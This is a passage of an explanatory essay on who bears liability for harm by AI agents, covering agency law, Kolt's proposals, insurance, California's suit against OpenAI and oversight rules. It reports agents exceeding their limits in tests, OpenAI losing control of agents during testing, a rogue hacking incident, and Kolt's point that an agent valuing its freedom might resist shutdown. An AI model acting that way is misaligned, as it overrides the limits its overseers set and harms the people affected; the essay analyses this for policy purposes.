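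A principal can use an agent's identity to check whose record she is reading, and anyone who suffers a loss can use it to help find someone who can pay for it, but identity does not improve the agent's choices.

### Why liability falls on makers and operators

Under American agency law, an agent must be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and obligations, so an AI agent can't owe its principal a duty or pay damages. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers whether developers could make AI agents respond to penalties by giving them money or freedom to lose. He thinks this could backfire because an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, the problem agency law tries to solve, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

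The law can instead give the people behind the agent a reason to be careful. Suppose a supplier could add a safeguard for $500 a job that cuts the chance of a $180,000 mistake from 2% to 1%, which cuts the average loss by $1,800 a job. A supplier who has to pay for mistakes will add it, but one whose customers bear the loss has much less reason to, unless customers can tell that the agent is safer.

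An insurer can charge an operator more if its agents lack safeguards, and Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often people had to reject an agent's actions could help set the price. The operator pays the premium, so insurance, like liability, affects the agent's choices only indirectly, through whoever builds and runs it. For the principal, both reduce the size of the loss if the agent chooses badly.

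It is hard to decide which company should pay because several contribute to the result. The developer trained the model, the supplier built the software around it, and the customer gave it a password and a goal. Under ordinary agency law, a principal's liability often depends on how much control it has over the agent, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising less. Kolt would assign liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the cloud-bill case, the developer is best placed to know how the model behaved in tests, but only the customer knows which machine runs its quarterly accounts.

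He also draws on the rule that principals are liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. That rule normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents because their behaviour is hard to predict. A company shouldn't escape liability by giving an agent a task so open-ended that nobody could foresee what it would do.

Kolt argued in early 2025 that harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence rather than from motives. In later tests, some agents exceeded their limits even though they had the skill to stay within them. This strengthens the case for holding the makers of agents liable, since training helps determine how an agent uses its skill.

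### California's suit and official rules

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing amounted to a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

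L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

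The defendants are OpenAI's foundation, its business and 100 parties that the state may name later. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be at most $200,000 per defendant, though it might count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI works could matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, which would restrict what its agents can reach during tests.

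Official rules on oversight also apply to companies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, requires human oversight of AI systems in certain high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and monitoring of those systems once they are on the market. An agent that cuts an ordinary company's cloud bill would probably fall outside the high-risk group. Kolt cites a 2023 US executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to disclose information about them, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

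A legal duty to have a person oversee an agent doesn't ensure that the person will catch its mistakes. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on how hard it is for people to check systems meant to outperform them. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control stays in the process mainly to take the blame. An engineer whose job is to approve 300 commands a day is in roughly that position.
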